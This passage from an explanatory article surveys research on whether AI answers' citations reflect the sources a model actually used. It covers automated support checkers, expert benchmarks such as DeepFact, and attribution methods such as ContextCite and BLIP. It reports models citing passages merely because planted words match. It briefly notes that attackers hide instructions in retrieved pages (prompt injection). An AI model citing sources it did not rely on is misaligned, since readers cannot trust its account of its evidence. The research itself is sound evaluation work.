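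Thakur and colleagues found GPT-4o lenient too. It labelled 1,211 of the 6,742 pairs "no support", while human judges gave 2,338 that label. Exact agreement was higher, at 72%, on a further 4,165 pairs where the human judges could see GPT-4o's label first, but some judges may have deferred to it. GPT-4o and the human judges agreed much more closely on whole systems. Their rankings of the 45 submissions had a correlation above 0.79, where 1 is an identical order. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with the open model GPT-OSS 120B. Individual errors partly cancel out in an average, so an automated judge can be accurate enough to compare two products but not to verify a particular citation.

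### One set of citations, several error rates

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers to scientific questions. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending mainly on how strict the checker was.

Tests on 208 human-labelled pairs from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, help explain the spread. The most lenient checker, AttrScore-3B, accepted 90% of supported claims and rejected 54% of unsupported ones. The strictest, a DeBERTa entailment classifier, accepted only 25% and rejected 97%. GPT-4o accepted 46% and rejected 92%. Much of the higher error rate therefore probably comes from strict checkers rejecting good citations. The SciFact figures can't apply exactly here, though, because a checker that rejected three quarters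 of good citations would have flagged far more than 18%.

AttrScore, DeBERTa and GPT-4o performed about equally well, each with an 87 to 90% chance of scoring a random supported claim above a random unsupported one (AUROC 0.87 to 0.90). Changing the threshold can make a strict checker lenient, but it does not make the checkers agree on individual cases. In a set of 300 cited sentences, when one checker flagged a sentence, another accepted it 60 to 80% of the time.

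Goo and colleagues propose choosing the threshold from known errors. Take *n* citations that people have labelled as unsupported and sort the checker's scores for them from lowest to highest. Then flag every new citation that scores no higher than the *k*th, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α is the share of bad citations one is willing to miss. With 99 labelled errors and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. The rule catches a new unsupported citation with a probability of at least 90%, provided the new errors resemble the labelled ones.

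The researchers first used easy errors, which paired a claim with an irrelevant passage from the right paper. A threshold that caught 90% of these caught only 37% of SciFact's unsupported claims, where the passage was usually on topic. A company that wants the guarantee therefore has to label errors from its own product.

### DeepFact and its revisable labels

All these results treat human labels as correct. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on deep research reports in *DeepFact*. They recruited PhD-level specialists, generated reports on questions the specialists had proposed in their own fields, and asked them to check selected claims. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among these, including 120 with planted errors such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualifier. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Since most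 of the hidden claims were false, this score mainly measures how well experts spot errors.

One reason may be that a single claim can take hours to check against the literature. Having several experts vote would be expensive, and few people may know the subject. Huang and colleagues instead let AI checkers challenge the labels, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. Each claim in the benchmark has a label and a written rationale.
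2. A new checker that disagrees with a label submits its own verdict and evidence.
3. An auditor, who may be an expert or another AI agent, compares the two rationales. If the challenger's is stronger, its verdict and rationale replace the old ones.
4. The new checker then gets its score against the revised labels.

The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9% as they audited three successively stronger agents. They switched about four times in five when they were wrong and the agent was right, and stood firm about as often when they were right and the agent was wrong, so they weren't simply deferring to the agents. The full benchmark has 944 claims from 20 reports and took over 400 hours of human work.

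Huang and colleagues also built a checker, DeepFact-Eval. It reads the whole report for context, searches for documents and summarizes them. It then questions each document about details that the summary left out, and searches again if the evidence is still thin. On the 621 test claims, with GPT-4.1 as the underlying model in every case, it compared with earlier checkers as follows:

| Checker | Method | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted |
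|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Splits text into small facts and judges them from search snippets | 55.9% | 40.6% |
| GPTResearcher | General deep research agent, adapted for checking | 69.1% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | Searches, then questions whole documents | 83.4% | 88.2% |

DeepFact-Eval beats SAFE by 27.5 percentage points and GPTResearcher by 14.3. SAFE is a weak baseline here. By the benchmark's published proportions, about 59% of the test claims are supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have beaten it. Snippets rarely contain the evidence for a claim that draws on a whole paper, and SAFE tends to reject claims when it can't find the evidence. GPTResearcher instead accepts claims on loosely related evidence.

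DeepFact-Eval also had an advantage because two of the three agents that challenged the benchmark's labels were versions of it. The final labels may therefore partly reflect its own searches. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can fit a benchmark to the agents that challenge it, and they plan new expert audits. On two outside datasets, SciFact and Factcheck-Bench, DeepFact-Eval matched 84.6% and 82.0% of the labels. Its estimated accuracy rose to 94.7% and 93.0% after a review of the disagreements. Reviewing disagreements alone can only raise the score, because it misses cases where the checker and the label agree but are both wrong.

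Checking one claim costs about $1.16, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cuts the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy falls to 76.3%.

### Sources of error

Splitting a claim into parts can change its meaning. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One common method extracts "France has a population of 64.5 million", which a source that includes the overseas departments would contradict. On ClearFacts, a collection of short claims with evidence supplied, a large Qwen model judging whole claims scored 86.2 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. Three methods that split the claims first scored between 81.1 and 85.9. Splitting is easier to justify for long answers, where a single verdict would give little indication of which part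 is wrong. But the splitter can also omit a claim, and no later step will detect the omission.

Sentences in research papers often mix a cited finding with the writer's own comment, which the source need not support. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite each claim before the search. The rewrite keeps only the part that the citation covers, makes the cited study the subject and spells out each proposition. This improved F1 by an average of 12% for classifiers and 10% for generative models, although the test set had only 144 citations.

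Support can also be spread over several passages. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, an answer gives airline weight limits of 50 kilograms for each checked bag and 5 kilograms for hand luggage, and each limit appears in a different document. A checker that looks at each document separately will find only partial support, although the two together support the whole sentence. In the papers that He and colleagues studied, annotators selected about seven evidence sentences per claim.

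When a document is long, developers may be tempted to check only the opening. Goo and colleagues warn that this inflates the measured error rate severalfold, and they instead move a window through the full passage. Thakur and colleagues found that human judges, too, sometimes overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage.

Such mistakes end up in the benchmarks. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) examined 1,749 items from fact-checking datasets and found 6.7% mislabelled and another 9.1% ambiguous. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items raised the F1 score of one Llama model from 66.9 to 78.1. Some apparent checker errors are therefore labelling errors. Even careful annotators disagree. Agreement among the three experts who labelled citations for He and colleagues was about 0.75, measured by kappa.

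A checker may also make the same mistakes as the writer. If the model that wrote a sentence misread the passage, it may misread it again as a judge, and Goo and colleagues list a preference for one's own output among the known faults of model judges. Using a different model may not be enough, because agreement between two models provides less confirmation than agreement between two independent judges would. Thakur and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B judge 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the human judge had disagreed. On the pairs that people had labelled from scratch, Llama's kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the human judge. The models were not always wrong, however, since an independent person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first human judge 31% of the time.

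Sharing evidence with the writer also limits a checker. When Huang and colleagues had AI agents audit one another, a weak agent auditing a strong one did about as well as the reverse. They concluded that the available evidence limited the auditors more than their judgement did. A checker that sees only the passages the writer saw can catch a misreading but cannot find a better source.

### What a perfect support checker would miss

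Even a checker that never made a mistake about support would pass a post-rationalized citation if the source happened to support the claim, as experiments with altered evidence confirm.

The checker also would not test whether the source was right. Goo and colleagues applied theirs to 843 items from PubMedQA, a set of medical questions in which the label records whether a study's conclusion is yes or no. Agreement was close to chance (κ = 0.02), as they had expected from a tool that tests only support. Counting sources does not solve the problem if they copy one another. The visitor guide may have taken its date from the county history, and the two pages would then be only one piece of evidence. *AutoVerifier* (2026) addresses this for technical literature by using shared authors, shared institutions and closeness in the citation network to rate how independent sources are. Those signals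 would not show that the visitor guide had copied the county history.

Omissions are even harder to detect. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) has a separate category for passages that support a claim when read alone but not when read in full context. Suppose the county history's next sentence reported that the electric lamp failed within a month and the keepers went back to oil until 1934. Passage A would still support the claim, but the claim would mislead readers. A checker that read the whole page could detect this, but it would miss the harbour archive's page if the filter had dropped it, because no citation leads there. Huang and colleagues raise the same objection to checking reports only against their own citations, which may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. DeepFact-Eval therefore searches more widely, but it has to find and select sources itself and can miss the same page.

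## Experiments that remove retrieved evidence

Support checks don't show whether a passage affected the answer. The simplest way to find out is to remove the passage and run the *write* step again. Such experiments can test whether a passage is necessary, meaning that the answer changes without it, and whether a set of passages is sufficient, meaning that the model gives the same answer from that set alone.

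A passage can be necessary or sufficient without being both. In the lighthouse case, Passages A and B both give 1931, and the model could probably take the date from either. If so, each is sufficient for the date, but neither is necessary while the other remains. If one passage instead named the engineer who fitted the lamp and another gave the year of that engineer's visit, both would be necessary and neither would be sufficient alone.

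### Leaving out one passage at a time

Comparing whole answers is a crude test. A model might give "1931" a probability of 0.9 with all the passages and 0.6 without Passage A, and write "1931" both times. Researchers who can see a model's probabilities therefore keep the original answer fixed and measure how likely the model is to write it from the shortened text. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of a source *sᵢ* as

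τᵢ = log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C*) − log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C* \ {*sᵢ*})

where *R* is the original response, *Q* is the question, *C* is the retrieved text, and *C* \ {*sᵢ*} is that text without the source. A high score means that the source made the response more likely, and a score of zero means that it made no difference. This is the simplest form of context attribution, which estimates how much each part of the supplied text influenced the output.

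Suppose the lighthouse model gives the following probabilities to the date in its sentence. The figures are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Passages supplied | Probability of "1931" | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.95 | – |
| B and C | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| A and C | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| C only | 0.10 | 2.25 |

The leave-one-out scores of A, B and C are only 0.01, 0.01 and 0, but removing A and B together makes the date more than nine times less likely. A passage can score low because another passage contains the same fact, which often happens with web search results, so a low score is weak evidence that a citation is unfaithful. A high score is better evidence that the passage affected the answer, but the passage may have misled the model, since an answer based on a misreading also depends on the passage.

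Testing every combination would expose the problem, but 40 passages have more than a trillion subsets.

### Random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, test a small random sample of combinations instead:

1. Remove each source with a probability of one half, and record the probability *p* of the original statement given what is left.
2. Repeat this, typically 32 times.
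3. Convert each *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this number from which sources were present.

The fitted model has the form

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w_d* *v_d*

where *vᵢ* is 1 if source *i* was present and 0 if not. The weight *wᵢ* is the source's score. ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most of them to exactly zero. This makes sense because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. It also keeps the cost down, since the number of removals needed grows with the number of sources that matter and only slowly with the total. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The same 32 runs can score every statement in an answer.

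Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They measured how far the statement's probability fell without the top-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effect of other random removals. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out scores, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. Both measures rely on removal, so the results show that ContextCite predicts the effects of removal well, but not whether those effects capture everything people mean when they say that a model "used" a source.

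Random removals handle the lighthouse case better than leave-one-out does, because a quarter of them remove both A and B. If C never makes a difference, a fit to all eight combinations gives A and B a weight of about 2.57 each, before the LASSO penalty, and gives C zero. The fit is still poor, since it predicts a probability of 0.83 without A (the true value is 0.94) and 0.27 without either A or B (the true value is 0.10).

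With ten copies of the date instead of two, only one removal in 1,024 would take out all of them, and 32 removals would probably never do so. Every copy would then score near zero again. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of problem when many sources contain the same information. They suggest testing the fit on a few held-back removals, but with ten copies the fit would probably look good on those too.

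ContextCite can also miss a source when one sentence in an answer follows from an earlier one, as many do in long reports. For example, a response might say, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When ContextCite scores the second sentence, it leaves the first in place, so removing the passage with the birth date may have little effect.

ContextCite does well when one source has a strong effect of its own. In tests with prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a retrieved page, it ranked the hidden instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. It can also complement a support check, because a statement is more likely to be wrong if the sources that most influenced it do not support it. Llama-3-8B was better at judging its own answers when given only the top-scoring sources than when given the whole text.

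### Cheaper estimates

Leave-one-out scoring requires one run of the model for each source, plus one for the full text. AttriBoT speeds this up by reusing the computation for the text before the removed source, which halves the work without changing the result. It also removes whole paragraphs first, then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. It can also use a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's answer. Together, these shortcuts can make scoring more than 300 times faster than it would be without them, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer.

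The paragraph shortcut relies on the scores of a paragraph's sentences adding up to the effect of removing the whole paragraph. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need facts from more than one document, the summed scores and the actual effect had a correlation of 0.97. In the lighthouse table, however, the scores of A and B add up to 0.02, and removing both has an effect of 2.25. The small model may introduce a different error. It probably stores fewer facts than the large one, so it may depend on passages that the large model did not need.

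In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) use earlier results to choose which passages to remove next. Their method, CAMAB, treats passages like slot machines that a gambler has to compare in a limited number of plays. It estimates each passage's weight and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. In each round, it draws a plausible set of weights, keeps only the passages with positive weights, runs the model and updates its estimates.

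Pan and colleagues report that this saves up to 30% of model runs. They compared CAMAB with ContextCite and with SHAP, an older method that averages a source's effect over many combinations. With 40 runs per question on HotpotQA, removing CAMAB's top-ranked sentence changed the answer more than removing the top-ranked sentence from either of the other two methods. On news summaries, CAMAB and SHAP performed about equally. They also compared the rankings with sentences that people had marked as evidence for 200 HotpotQA questions. CAMAB's top-ranked sentence was one of these 78% of the time, compared with 68% for SHAP. This is encouraging, but the sentences that support an answer may not be the ones that influenced the model.

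CAMAB also records how its estimates for different passages vary together. In a case study, these correlations clustered by subtopic and indicated which passages could substitute for one another. The lighthouse scores lack this information, though one case study does not show how reliably the method finds it.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, remove the dependence on the length of the prompt. Instead of deleting each token (a word or part of a word), their algorithm treats deletion as the end of a gradual fading. It uses derivatives in random directions to estimate what would happen if each token faded out completely, and calculates the effect exactly for the few tokens whose estimates look least reliable. To estimate all the leave-one-out values with an error proportional to ε, it needs on the order of

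√(log(1/ε)) / ε

evaluations of the model. For ε = 0.01 this comes to about 215, multiplied by some constant, whether the prompt has ten thousand tokens or a million.

The guarantee holds only if the model is stable, which roughly means that complicated interactions between tokens have effects that shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can work with substantially fewer evaluations. In experiments on a small retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, they found behaviour consistent with stability. Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run because it includes derivatives, which customers of a commercial model usually cannot compute. Both this algorithm and AttriBoT estimate leave-one-out scores, so redundant passages would still score near zero however fast or precise the estimate.

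### ProvenAI's uncited sources

In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) set out to compare the documents a model cites with the documents that affect its answer. Their system retrieves ten documents for each HotpotQA question, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answers with up to two citations. On 7,405 questions, it answered 53.53% correctly and had a mean "citation fidelity" of 71.55%.

Citation fidelity here measures how well the titles of the cited documents match those the benchmark lists as evidence. It does not involve removing retrieved evidence, and a document with the right title may still fail to support the sentence that cites it. Faizan and Alharthi turned removal off for the full run because it would have required eleven model runs per question instead of one.

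Their evidence about influence is a single worked case, the question "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?" The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two expected documents. The software then removed each of the ten documents in turn and generated a new answer. It had no access to probabilities, so it scored each document by how much the output changed:

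φ = 0.8 Δ*a* + 0.2 Δ*c*

Here Δ*a* is the change in the answer's words and Δ*c* is the change in its citations, both on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, one of the two cited documents was influential, while seven of the eight uncited documents changed the output.

This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often uncited sources influence answers. It is also hard to interpret, because the threshold for "influential" was the median score for that question, so about half the documents or more will count as influential almost regardless of their scores. The ten scores averaged 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest must have been at least 0.65, meaning that removing any one document changed most of the output.

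Faizan and Alharthi suggest that the uncited pages about other American filmmakers may have reinforced the answer. Alternatively, this small model may rewrite its answer after almost any change to the prompt. Replacing each document with irrelevant text of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. So would recording whether the verdict changed or only the wording.

Uncited sources can also matter before the model starts writing. Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) study systems in which an agent explores a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) and then cites a few of the items it visited. They isolated, removed and masked both cited and uncited items, and found that the cited evidence was often necessary. They argue that citations should also account for the path through the graph and the uncited items along it.

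The same applies to web searches. Suppose an early page in the lighthouse run named the engineer, and a search for that name then found Passage A. Removing the early page from the input to *write* would change nothing, but if it were removed before the second search, the system would not find Passage A. Most of the methods here test only the final model call, so they would miss that page's contribution.

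### Passages the model already knows

A passage can also score near zero because the model already knows its contents. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by teaching models new material. They built a dataset of 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, each with a text made from six passages. Three passages came from a collection used for extra training, and three came from a collection left out of it. They compared attribution scores before and after the training for three models and four methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT.

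Scores from the three methods that rely on the answer's probability fell after training, and the rankings changed too. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56 across the models and methods, where 1 means identical.

Trinh and colleagues also measured sufficiency and necessity through accuracy, using the passages that each method ranked highest:

sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top passages − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

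necessity = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top passages) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

Before the extra training, Qwen3-32B got the full benefit of all six passages from just the three ranked highest by TracLLM, a method for long texts (a sufficiency of 1.00). But removing those three lost only 44% of the benefit. The other three could evidently replace much of what the top three contributed, as Passage B can replace Passage A.

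Trinh and colleagues then tested whether the scores could be used to identify passages from the training collection. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the methods was designed for this, so the researchers had to write their own rules for turning scores into labels. The labels also indicate only whether a passage was in the training collection, not whether the model used its memory for a particular question. Testing that directly would require cases designed so that the source of the answer is known in advance.

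Whether a low score for a familiar passage is a mistake depends on how the score is used. Trinh and colleagues regard it as a failure, because a system that discards low-scoring passages might discard evidence that readers need. The score is accurate in a limited sense for judging whether a citation is faithful, because removing the passage would not change the answer. But irrelevant, duplicated and familiar passages can all get the same score.

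### BLIP and sufficient evidence

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* presents BLIP, a system that looks for sufficient evidence: a small part of a text from which the model gives the same answer as it does from the whole text. One use is a database of police use-of-force records, for which journalists need officers' names from more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. They often read whole files, dozens of pages long, to check the names.

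Let *T* be a text made up of sentences, *Q* a question, *L* a model and *A* = *L*(*T*, *Q*) its answer. The definitions are:

- A *verifiable provenance* is a subset *P* of the sentences, in their original order, for which *L*(*P*, *Q*) is equivalent to *A*.
- It is *minimal* if removing any one sentence changes the answer.
- It is *strictly minimal* if no smaller subset of it gives the answer.

When two answers differ in wording, another model call judges whether they are equivalent, as "2012" and "year 2012" are. In a test on 2,000 sentence pairs, such judges were right about 94% of the time.

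BLIP searches in two phases:

1. **Prune.** It divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. It adds blocks from the top of the ranking until the model gives the original answer. If about eight blocks are not enough, it switches to a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible cut-off points.
2. **Refine.** It deletes sentences from what remains, trying one, then two, then four at a time, and returns to one whenever a deletion changes the answer. It repeats this until no single sentence can go.

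Deleting one sentence at a time from the full text would also work, but on scientific papers this took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as answering the original question. On five datasets, BLIP's recommended version took four to ten seconds and left about 3% to 11% of the text. It added 1.1 to 1.4 times the cost of answering the question, so the total cost slightly more than doubled.

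In the lighthouse case, BLIP could return either Passage A or Passage B as evidence for the date, since each is enough on its own. Leave-one-out scoring misses both because they are redundant. BLIP can also look for several minimal sets, and finding up to five raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the original question.

### When more text changes the answer

A minimal set may still be larger than necessary, because adding one sentence can spoil an answer and adding another can restore it. The BLIP paper calls a task strongly monotonic if every set that contains a verifiable provenance also gives the answer. It calls a task weakly monotonic if, for any verifiable provenance, all the remaining sentences can be added back one at a time in some order that gives the answer at every step.

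Three models gave the original answer with 88% to 94% of randomly chosen larger sets. The paper presents these figures as the share of tasks that are strongly monotonic, but a single set that changes the answer disqualifies a task, so the true share could be lower. The paper reports weak monotonicity for 97% to 99% of tasks.

The paper also states that a minimal provenance is always strictly minimal when the task is weakly monotonic, but this does not follow from its definition. Suppose a text has four sentences, and the model gives the answer from {1}, {1, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 3} and the full text, but from no other subset. Each of these sets can be expanded to the full text one sentence at a time without losing the answer, so the task is weakly monotonic. BLIP could delete sentence 4 first and then be unable to reduce {1, 2, 3} any further, although sentence 1 alone is enough. Strong monotonicity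 rules this out. The problem matters little in practice, since the larger set still reproduces the answer and a reader only has to check a few extra sentences.

### Asking models to name their evidence

An alternative to searching is to ask the model which sentences it used. BLIP numbered the sentences in each text, gave the model its question and answer, and asked which sentences had contributed. It then checked whether those sentences alone reproduced the answer. The test used 500 question-document pairs in each of five datasets.

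| Model | Named evidence reproduced the answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 74% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 53% |

The paper's summary that roughly half of the named evidence failed fits only Gemini 2 Flash. GPT-4o's failure rate was about a quarter. All three models are old, and newer ones may do better.

A model can fail the test even when it chose good evidence. A sentence such as "we employed 29,239 people" may be enough for a reader who knows which report it comes from, but not for a model if the company's name appears only in an earlier sentence. BLIP therefore keeps the earlier mention of the company. The test measures whether the evidence is complete enough for the model, which is in some ways a stricter standard than whether a person would find it convincing.

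BLIP scores 100% on the same test because it returns only sets that have already passed it. A better comparison uses two groups of 100 questions about tables, for which the benchmark lists the correct rows. BLIP's selection always included these rows and matched them exactly for 96% to 100% of questions, depending on the table and the difficulty. The models that named their own evidence matched the rows exactly for 58% to 83% of questions.

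Eight participants rated BLIP's evidence 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by similarity search. This small study suggests that sufficient evidence helps people check an answer, whether or not the model relied on it.

### What reproducing an answer proves

Even with BLIP's guarantee, the answer could have come from parametric memory both times. A model that learned in training that Carrow Head got electric light in 1931 can give that date whether it is shown Passage A, Passage C or a page about lighthouse paint.

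Minimality offers some protection because, if the model gives the same answer with no text, the refining phase should normally delete the last sentence too and return nothing. But the paper does not report how often this happened or test the models without any text. A model that knows an answer may also withhold it when the text is missing, for example because it was instructed to answer only from the sources.

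Text can also prompt a model to recall an answer that the text doesn't contain. Suppose the question is "When did this lighthouse get electric light?" and one sentence in the text only names Carrow Head. If the model remembers the date, that sentence could be both sufficient and minimal, even though it doesn't mention electric light. The exact matches on the table questions suggest that this was rare there, since a model working from memory would have depended little on having exactly the right rows. It is more likely with questions about famous people or well-known companies.

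The paper acknowledges that reproducing an answer is different from supporting it. It defines a "true provenance" as one from which a person would reach the same answer, and leaves people to decide which provenances qualify. In one example, the question is when a scientific paper came out, and one minimal set is a reference-list entry for a different paper from the same year. That entry reproduces the answer without supporting it, and Passage C could do the same in the lighthouse example.

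A minimal set is also useless for some kinds of question. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so 3 alone reproduces the answer without explaining it. If someone asks which officers a file mentions at most three times, one mention of each officer may be enough for the model to give the same answer, but a reader would need to see the whole file to check it. The paper therefore recommends the method for extraction, for questions that combine several facts, and for counts and sums that can only grow as the text gets longer, but advises against relying on it for averages and for questions about what is absent. If the question is ambiguous or the original answer is wrong, there is no true provenance to find.

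Randomness may also change a model's answer between runs, even when the text stays the same. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose its most probable word each time, and ran 500 questions from each of three datasets 50 times. After they grouped equivalent wordings, the most common answer accounted for 97% to 99.8% of runs. BLIP treats outputs as equally good if their probabilities are within 0.01 of the highest. This rule affected fewer than 1% of cases.

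These repeated runs used the full text, but BLIP tests many shortened texts during its search, and the model may be less certain when it has barely enough information to answer. Answers will also vary more in products that use a higher temperature. The method covers only a single model call, so applying it to a pipeline with several searches and summaries would need further work.

For ContextCite, BLIP and leave-one-out alike, two extra runs would help to explain a low necessity score. One supplies only the passage in question, and the other supplies no passages at all. The results would usually differ as follows:

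| Why the passage scored near zero | Answer from that passage alone | Answer with no passages |
|---|---|---|
| It was irrelevant | Different | Different |
| Another passage contained the same fact | Same | Different |
| The model already knew the fact | Same | Same |

The last row does not show whether the model used Passage A or memory when it had both. If the model can give 1931 from either one, removal shows only that each would have been enough.

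## Experiments that alter or plant evidence

Altering a passage, unlike removing it, can make it disagree with the model's memory. If every page in the lighthouse run gave 1907 instead of 1931, a model relying on the pages would write 1907, while one relying on memory would still write 1931. Another test leaves the evidence unchanged and adds some of the answer's words to a different passage. If the model then cites that passage instead, it probably chose the citation by matching words.

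### Planted phrases

Wallat and colleagues published a planting test in December 2024. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The test had four steps:

1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages, attaching citations to short phrases.
2. The researchers copied one cited phrase onto the end of another document.
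3. They ran the model again with the altered document among its passages.
4. They checked whether the model now cited that document for the same phrase.

One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. In its new answer, the model cited that passage as well.

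The results depended on which document received the phrase:

| Document with the planted phrase | Cases | Phrase reappeared in the new answer | Model cited the document | Share of reappearances | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

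The researchers discarded cases in which the phrase did not reappear, because they could no longer compare the citations. The well-known figure of 57% is therefore 273 of 476 planted phrases, in the condition with the highest rate. The experiment did not measure what share of Command R+'s ordinary citations are unfaithful.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) states in the abstract of its published version that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. Its conclusion more accurately refers to 57% of "such insertions". Later papers, including *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026), have repeated the abstract's wording.

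The test depends on the altered documents containing no real evidence for the answer. To check this, Wallat and colleagues took the cases in which the model had cited an altered document and gave it only that document. It produced the original phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, though they had expected almost none. When given the documents it had originally cited, it produced the phrase in roughly 30% to 40%. The altered documents were evidently worse sources, but the comparison is weak because the model usually didn't produce the phrase even from the original sources.

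Command R+ also cited about three documents per statement. It could add the Nixon passage to its citations without dropping a better source, which makes the test easy to fail.

### A control for the planted words

A model might cite an altered document for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compared each planted run with a control run on the same passages without those words. They define the attributable rate as

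*P*(cites the document | words planted) − *P*(cites the document | words not planted)

They planted four words from the model's own sentence and allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to choose between sources. The value of the control depends on where the words go:

- In a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite, the control rate is zero by construction. Deleting the planted words restores the original input, and a model running without randomness then repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage.
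- In a random passage from another question, the new passage might attract a citation by itself. This needed extra runs, in which models cited the foreign passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%.
- In a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, the control rate is 100% if a citation anywhere in the answer counts, because the researchers selected the passage for being cited.

The last of these shows why a control matters. The raw rates were 79% to 90%, but subtracting the control rate leaves −10 to −21 percentage points. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the sentence that contained the words they had planted, the attributable rate was 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues had also tied each citation to its phrase, so this objection does not undermine their 55% figure.

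Khan and Bhuyan also kept the cases that the earlier test had discarded. In control runs with nothing planted, the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers because the model had written them before. Their reappearance is therefore weak evidence that the planting had any effect.

The main results come from words planted in uncited passages. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers asked it about 500 questions from each of four datasets and tested the cited sentences in the answers it gave:

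| Dataset | Source of passages | Citations that moved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as about one citation in seven. That matches Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the three Wikipedia datasets together give 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. Khan and Bhuyan also report a pooled rate of 10.7% for all four datasets, but the counts total 170 of 1,987, or 8.6%. The low rate on web pages may be due to the type of text or to RAGTruth's longer answers, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

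In one case, the question was who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, even though the article about Ledger was still available and still supported the answer.

This case also illustrates an objection that Khan and Bhuyan raise. Once the words are planted, the cited passage does contain them, so the model may just be following its instruction to answer from the passages. The cartoon summary already mentioned the Joker, and "Heath Ledger plays the" comes close to stating the answer. Nobody has checked the flagged cases by hand to see how often the altered passage could pass for evidence.

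Even without this problem, a moved citation is a fault in the altered run, and the model's original citation of the Heath Ledger article may have been faithful. The one-in-seven figure therefore measures how easily a few matching words can attract a citation. The share of unfaithful citations in an ordinary set could be higher or lower.

### Training on correct answers

Developers now train search agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and receives a reward when an automatic check finds the final answer correct. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this also improves citations. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three agents that other researchers had trained from it, giving all four models the same passages and prompt. These are the rates for words planted in uncited passages:

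| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

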